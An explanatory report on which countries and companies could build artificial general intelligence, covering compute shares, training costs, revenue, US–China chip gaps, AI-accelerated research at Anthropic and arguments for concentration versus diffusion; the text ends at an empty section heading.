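# Which Countries and Companies Could Build AGI

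## What it takes to build general AI and how capacity is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* and acknowledge that the term is disputed, since some researchers avoid it and others prefer "transformative AI". The definition covers research, programming and office work but excludes physical labour. Because it requires only "most" cognitive work, an AGI could still perform poorly at some of this work. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable general models today. AI policy researchers disagree about whether AGI will come only from these companies or whether other countries and smaller companies will also be able to build it.

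Narrow AI works in one domain. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do almost nothing else. A narrow-AI firm is a company that built its AI for a single domain, such as trading, driving or recommending videos.

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. A frontier developer trains general models at or very near the frontier. A follower reaches the same level later, and the follower lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a follower's model matching it.

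A middle power is usually a state with substantial economic and scientific means other than the United States or China, such as France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others' models are used. The paper sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations of training compute (the total arithmetic that goes into training a model), a figure taken from California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are boundary cases, because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute. This definition suits a study of regulation better than the question of who could build AGI, since a country would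 stop being a middle power once one of its companies succeeded. The threshold also measures compute rather than capability, so a company with better methods could reach the frontier without crossing it.

### The four inputs

Analysts often speak of an "AI triad" of compute, data and algorithms, and Negele and colleagues organise their forecast around it. To assess who can build what, it helps to add the researchers who invent the algorithms and the money that pays for everything. The four inputs are then compute, researchers, money, and accumulated know-how and data. The way a developer trains a model shows most clearly what each one does.

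A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch, an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the correct tokens become more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern system's ability comes from this one process, and that the many other techniques in use mostly harness it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The standard measure of success is log-perplexity, also called the loss:

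L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text that was not in the model's training data, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of L, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If that probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

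OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on its own code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, according to values that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, read off the company's chart. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes this as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. But a loss curve cannot show how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better algorithms or data, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to catch up. Outsiders also cannot use these losses to rank companies, because each company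 tests on its own data.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks that a grader can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this stage to turn a good predictor into a system that reasons at length and carries out long tasks. This stage also uses compute, because the model must generate many attempts, and it requires people to build the tasks and graders.

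Compute is the easiest input to count. Analysts measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is less than a fifth of one percent of the world's stock. A rich state or a large company could therefore cross the line that Schwab and colleagues use. A frontier developer needs far more chips than a single run requires, because it also runs experiments to decide which large run is worth doing and serves its customers from the same kind of hardware.

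Researchers choose the model's design, run the experiments, work out why training runs go wrong and decide what to try next. AI now does part of this work. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). If that continues, compute could partly substitute for researchers, which would favour whoever has the most chips.

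AI developers need money for chips and staff. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion, against annualised revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, against about $70 billion. These commitments are promises of future spending, and both companies need money from customers or investors to meet them. A newcomer without a product can raise money only from investors or a government. The hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own very large fleets of data centres, can use profits from their other businesses.

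Know-how and data are harder to buy. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 80 came out without their training code and only four with open-source code. The leading American laboratories also no longer disclose the size of their datasets. A follower can therefore see what a frontier model does but not how its developer built it. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, and one projection from the research institute Epoch AI is that the supply of human text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no firm evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace human text in pretraining. However, careful selection can make the available data much more useful. After its makers pruned and curated its training data, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This is an example of better algorithmic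 efficiency, which means that a developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of capability.

### Leading, reproducing and adapting

Arguments about whether a country "can build" advanced AI often run together three capacities that call for very different amounts of these inputs.

Leading the frontier takes all four at once and at the largest scale, because nobody has yet shown which methods will work. Reproducing a known capability takes less, because the follower knows the target is reachable, reads the published research, and buys chips that have become cheaper for the same performance. It may also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Adapting an existing model takes the least, because a small team with modest hardware can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and adjust it to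 a language or an industry.

Adapting an existing model can still make serious capabilities widely available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Being able to use the model this way does not give someone the means to train GLM 5.3, let alone its successor. If the original developer stops releasing weights, anyone adapting its models is left with the last published version. The size of this disadvantage depends on the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Governments sometimes describe an adapted model as a national one, so a useful question about any such project is how much of it would remain without the underlying foreign model.

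People mean two things when they say that AGI might come "late". In late arrival, the first AGI appears only after many more years of development. In late entry, a developer builds AGI some time after another has already done so. If nobody builds AGI until 2045, the first developer to succeed will have no finished AGI to copy, and may not exist yet. The candidates will depend on two decades of change in chip costs, where researchers work and which companies survive.

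Now suppose that an American company builds AGI in 2029 and others follow in 2033. The candidates in 2033 are mostly organisations already at work today. They know that AGI can be built, and they may be able to hire people who built it or distil the first system. They also face a rival with a four-year start, which may have used its AGI to speed up its research. Perhaps they also face a government that restricts the sale of chips or access to models. A laboratory in Seoul or Paris that could never have built AGI first might well appear on this second list. The two cases can also combine, with the first AGI in 2045 and many followers by 2050.

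### Counting developers

A plain count of developers gives a giant and a start-up the same weight. The effective number of developers corrects for this by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a resource such as training compute, the squares of their shares add up to 0.30 (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and one divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. Four developers with equal shares would give exactly 4. If one developer held 97 percent and the other three held 1 percent each, the result would be about 1.06, close to the 1 that a monopoly would give.

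The production of notable AI models in 2025 looks like a contest between two countries when counted by place, but like a fairly open field when counted by organisation. By Stanford HAI's tally, organisations in the United States produced 50 such models, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each, which gives an effective number of 2.3 places. The twenty organisations that the same report lists, from OpenAI with 19 models down to several with one, give an effective number of about 10. Both numbers probably overstate how many places or organisations could build AGI, since a notable model can still be small or specialised.

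Earlier attempts to map the field counted projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the first of these surveys in 2017. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the projects were American, and most were in companies or universities. The three largest were Google's DeepMind in London, OpenAI, and the Human Brain Project, an academic consortium led from Lausanne. All six projects in China were small, though some belonged to organisations with the means to expand them quickly.

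Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. The United States led 32 of them, China five and the United Kingdom four; Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each. Private companies hosted 39 at least in part, universities 15 and governments three. The count rose from 45 to 72 almost entirely because the team searched more widely, adding the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub as sources. The team worked out that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

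These counts were a poor guide to who would reach the frontier, largely because any project actively working toward AGI qualified, however few resources it had. The surveyors excluded projects that announced the aim but showed little other activity. Among the rest, a small GitHub project counted as much as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The surveyors also left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. They did so because there was too much deep learning to cover project by project, and it would have dominated the surveys. But deep learning is the method behind every frontier model of 2026. Google Brain, Amazon, Apple and Alibaba were all listed in an appendix of excluded groups, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Five years later, Alibaba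 released 11 notable models, more than any organisation except OpenAI and Google.

The sizes of the projects were more useful than their number, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers might concentrate on the larger ones. But only two of the four largest in 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind, went on to lead the field. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were both efforts to simulate brains.

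### Who leads in December 2026

American companies make the leading AI models, and the order among them changes within weeks. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead with 60 by the first week of November. On 8 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth, 18 points behind.

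Other measures rank the American companies differently. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Parekh puts the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI level on it at about 174. The Arena ranking is based on users' blind votes between anonymous answers, so it reflects taste as much as ability. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from a Chinese technology site, lists Google in the first three places, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in seventh. The best Chinese entry is Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, in 22nd. These rankings cover only released models, and OpenAI has an internal model with a log-perplexity near 0.73, lower than that of any model it sells.

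The leading AI companies are of two types. Anthropic and OpenAI are specialists that set out to build general AI; Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and OpenAI remains private. Google and Meta are older technology companies that fund their models from other businesses. China has both types, including specialists such as MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu and large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. No company from a middle power has a model in Artificial Analysis's top ten.

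## The case that a few American and Chinese firms will keep the capacity

The case for lasting concentration is that the leading companies can use their lead to extend it. Frontier models cost several times more to train each year, so only companies with very large revenues or very rich backers can pay for the next one. The companies with the best models earn most of the revenue, which they spend on compute to train better models. Their rivals run out of money even if the leaders do nothing to keep them out. Once AI does a large share of AI research, the company with the best AI also improves fastest, and a follower that was a year behind falls further back.

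This argument fits China less well. Chinese AI companies earn far less than the American leaders, but China has the second-largest stock of AI chips, its own chip designer in Huawei, and large platform companies that can fund models from their other businesses.

### Training costs and revenue

Training compute for the largest language models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although data on closed models are sparse after early 2025. Chips also deliver about 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, so the hardware cost of the largest run rises roughly three to four times a year. If the largest run cost $100 million in one year, the largest run three years later would cost $3 billion to $6 billion. This estimate may be too high, since Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026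 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. It applies only to the frontier, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls over time.

Total spending on compute is easier to observe than the cost of a single training run. According to media reports, OpenAI's bill for cloud compute was $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second. These sums cover experiments and serving customers as well as training.

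Revenue has kept up so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and has more than doubled since. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster than before.

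This link could break if customers decide a cheaper model is good enough. Todd expects competition from open models to keep prices below the value AI provides. If customers will pay less extra for frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic could be unable to pay for the compute they have already promised to buy.

The loop also works against China's companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of the institute's findings. If revenue from models were the only source of money, Chinese developers would drop out along with those of every other country except the United States. To stay among the leaders, they need companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to keep subsidising the work, or the state to do so.

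### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI calculated these shares by tracking purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and converting them to H100-equivalents based on their top speed on 8-bit arithmetic. The dataset misses some owners, and a chip's actual performance depends on the task.

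Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI therefore also estimated, more tentatively, how much compute each of the five best-supplied frontier developers could use at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power |
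| Anthropic | 1 or more | An OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts; one Amazon campus alone held about 0.5 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | Known data centres, mostly in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 | Google's cloud business takes about half |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 | Feeds and advertising use much of the rest |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI's share of the running total comes to 10 to 15 percent, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Compute is spread fairly evenly among the five, with an effective number of developers a little over four based on the rough values in the table. These data fit a future with a few leaders better than one with a single winner.

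### How far the concentration could go

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch works through what would happen if this difference lasted. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

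share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share is about 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80 percent within five years. Under the formula, the share would pass 100 percent after about five and a half years, so before then either the two companies' growth would have to slow or world production would have to speed up. If all five developers began with 40 percent and grew at the same relative rate, they would use up the remaining compute in a little over three years.

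Epoch calls the illustration naïve and says the growth might stall once the leaders use most of the world's compute, because they could then grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and data centres. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product, and already took most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. To keep frontier compute growing fourfold a year from that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $2 trillion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, assumes that growth in world AI capacity, measured in power, will slow from about 2.2 times a year now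 to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that make advanced chips.

A stall in growth would not by itself spread the capacity to others. If growth slowed when two companies held 80 percent of the compute, they would still hold 80 percent. Newcomers would gain more if growth stalled early because investors lost patience while the leaders still held a fifth or a third of the compute.

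### American and Chinese shares

Published figures for China's share of world AI compute range from 5 to 18 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of known chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of chips, by the country where they ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
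| Number of chips | 2026 | not given | about 18% |
| Computing power of chips, by owner | 2026 | not given | about 5% |
| Electrical power of chips, by owner | 2026 | not given | about 11% |

The oldest row comes from Epoch AI's list of individual clusters, which assigns each cluster to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it. Epoch's newer work on chip imports, published in October 2026, uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (商傳媒, 2026), this method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips can be traced in trade data. The same report puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the American lead is growing. China has a larger share of chips than of computing power because many of its chips are weaker models.

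Europe 2031 takes both figures from Epoch's data on chip owners. China's share is 11 percent when measured in gigawatts but 5 percent when measured in computing power, because Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same computation. Gigawatts are useful for planning electricity grids, but computing power is the better measure of who could train a frontier model.

Smuggling may account for part of the remaining gap between 5 percent by owner and 10 percent by location. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. This implies a total near 2 million, about 10 percent of all the compute sold by then. Some of these chips can show up in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia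 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

None of these measures count the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast was made before new American licensing rules for such rentals took effect. The 5 percent figure therefore probably greatly understates the capacity Chinese developers can use.

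Chinese companies also have less compute at any one site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated the power available to the computers from the number of cooling units on each building and the heat those units could remove. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that some were already running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and put the site's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

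China is short of good chips more than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as much, although published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The ratio for AI computing power is about seven to one, according to the customs data. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026.

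China is nevertheless well ahead of any third country. Europe 2031 puts all of Europe at about 5 percent of world capacity, measured by power, which is less than half of China's share. Its default forecast for 2031 is a little under 70 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China, slightly over 5 percent for Europe, and about 11 percent for the rest of the world.

### Whether more compute means better models

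Companies with more compute do not always have better models. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and its cloud bill that year was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, yet a year later its models were level with or ahead of OpenAI's. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute and xAI had two of the largest data centres, but neither has a model in Artificial Analysis's top ten. Google, which had the most chips, held first place only briefly in the autumn.

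But every company at the top has at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and no developer with much less has joined them. The evidence suggests that a company needs a large supply of compute to lead the frontier, and that talent and methods decide the order among those that have it. This weakens the argument that the loop will keep today's first company in first place, but it barely affects the argument that the leader will come from a small group.

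### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, the leading firms may also extend their lead in methods. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how far this has gone. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

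The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

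METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

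The redactions go much further than that. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. If that is right, the company has know-how that its rivals lack and would benefit from, as the case for concentration predicts.

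Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

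Some readers of the public data see a smaller change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With only about a year of data since the change, it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration. The difference matters for followers, who can catch up after a single jump but would fall steadily further behind a rival that improves twice as fast.

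A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the argument in steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn come from labour and from compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

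pace of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because each discovery makes the next one harder. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported, although such self-reports are weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

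By the same formula, a laboratory with equally good AI researchers but only a quarter of the leader's compute for experiments would work at half the leader's pace. Access to a leader's models therefore narrows the gap without closing it, and the leaders use their newest models internally before they sell them. However, METR studied only one company, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a follower. Followers could speed up as much as the leader, so the claim that AI research assistance widens the lead remains an inference.

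### Compute outside the top laboratories

The obvious objection to this argument is that a government or large company that wanted to build AGI could redirect existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied developers were using about 6 million of the world's 16 million running H100-equivalents, which left about 10 million for other uses. One percent of those would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each lasting about 100 days.

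Defenders of the concentration view can reply that these chips already have owners and uses. Many are used to select posts and advertisements for social media, run open-weight models, generate video or serve cloud customers, and their owners would lose income by moving them to a speculative training run. Most belong to the same five hyperscalers, which already rent capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic or train frontier models themselves. The leading firms can also outbid others for capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competing frontier developer, up to $15 billion a year for the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, while the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent across the industry.

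The reply is weaker for companies that own large fleets of chips and for governments that can act without regard to profit. By outside estimates, Meta was dividing its compute about equally between frontier AI and its recommendation systems in mid-2025. Late that year it made frontier AI a priority, promised its new laboratory industry-leading compute and signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon and Microsoft could do the same, and Epoch notes that their internal efforts may already have a great deal of compute. Redirecting chips could add several giant companies to the list of candidates. A government without a large domestic fleet would have to buy or rent compute from those same companies, or compete with them for new chips. The factories that make those chips already run close to full capacity, according to Europe 2031.

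## The case that later arrival means more developers

People who expect the capacity to build AGI to spread usually accept that frontier systems get more expensive every year. But they argue that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach as methods and chips improve, so dozens of organisations may soon be able to afford what only one can afford today. If AGI is a fixed level, the number of organisations able to build it should grow over time.

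### Two early statements

Asya Bergal made a version of the argument in a short 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bergal worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Large organisations were making most of the progress, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded thief. These organisations also had a reason to keep publishing, because secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers. If individuals gained access to much more compute, and unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI, the danger could appear suddenly.

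The point about publishing has held up least well, because the leading American laboratories now disclose little about how they train their models and still attract researchers. But several Chinese developers release their models' weights, which gives others the models' capabilities even when the training methods stay private.

Bergal was mostly describing late entry. In December 2022 Siméon Campos, an AI governance researcher, made forecasts about late arrival, comparing AGI that comes before 2030 with AGI that comes later. If it came before 2030, he gave an 85 percent chance that the builder would be an organisation already trying to build it, which meant one of fewer than 15 companies, and a 60 percent chance that compute would still be centralised at that point.

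If AGI came after 2030, he thought there was a 90 percent chance that more companies would be in the race and an 80 percent chance that some governments would be too. He gave a 90 percent chance that there would be more compute suppliers, counting only those with over 1 percent of their market, and an 85 percent chance that China would be more likely to lead than if AGI came earlier. The 85 percent is his confidence that China's chances would be better, not his estimate of those chances. He gave China only about a 35 percent chance of catching up with the West by 2035.

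Campos thought the leading companies' main protection was accumulated expertise. They had built up large internal libraries of code and tricks, which an organisation starting from scratch was unlikely to match within a couple of years. More time would reduce this advantage, let governments notice what AGI was worth, and let new chip makers enter the market. He thought it plausible that more than 50 companies would be in the race by 2030, because so many had joined in 2022.

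### What falling costs do

The case depends heavily on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then modelled a model's capability C as

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The measured value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year. The estimates differed widely between the three families, and the full range ran from no improvement to a factor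 of 50.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year. Three years later, it costs $1 billion divided by 6³, or about $5 million. If chips also deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, the figure drops to about $2 million.

Other estimates of the yearly gain give very different costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

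| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after three years of a capability that costs $1 billion today |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | $125 million |
| 3 times | $37 million |
| 6 times | $4.6 million |
| 10 times | $1 million |
| 50 times | $8,000 |

The last row is hard to believe, but even the first would make a capability affordable for many companies and most governments. These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs may not fall at the same rate.

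Meanwhile the leader keeps spending more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At the upper rate, a frontier training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $43 billion in three years. Because the leader also has better methods, its newest model would have about 9,300 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) as the $5 million model.

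The spread view is therefore strong if AGI is a fixed level of capability, and much weaker if developers need to keep up with the leader. Treating AGI as a fixed level is reasonable because AGI is defined in terms of human performance, which changes slowly. It is also right for Bergal's worry, since an unsafe AGI could do serious harm even if better systems existed. But a company selling AI services or a state seeking a military advantage cares more about how its systems compare with its rivals'.

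The same arithmetic shows how long a smaller budget delays a developer. If it can spend a tenth of what the first developer spent, and its budget stays fixed, it must wait until costs have fallen tenfold:

delay = log(10) / log(6) ≈ 1.3 years

With a hundredth of the budget, the delay is about 2.6 years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the delay is 3.3 years with a tenth of the budget and 6.6 years with a hundredth. At the original, faster rate of efficiency growth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about nine months if its budget also grew 3.5-fold a year, as the leader's does. These estimates assume that the follower has the same methods as the leader.

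These calculations support the claim that developers can enter late, after AGI has been built, more directly than the claim that a later arrival means more developers. Until someone builds AGI, there is no working method whose cost can fall, and the first to succeed will probably be among the biggest spenders at the time, whether that is 2029 or 2045. A later arrival would add developers only if something narrows the gap in spending or makes spending matter less. For example, investors might stop funding ever larger runs, which would let others catch up with the leaders' budgets, or AGI might need a new idea that a small group could find.

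Campos pointed out in the discussion of his forecast that even France could put $50 billion into AGI on its own. At the time, he thought the largest training runs cost at most about $200 million, so $50 billion would have bought a huge lead. But in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, $50 billion would last about 15 months.

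### Frontier models trained with little compute

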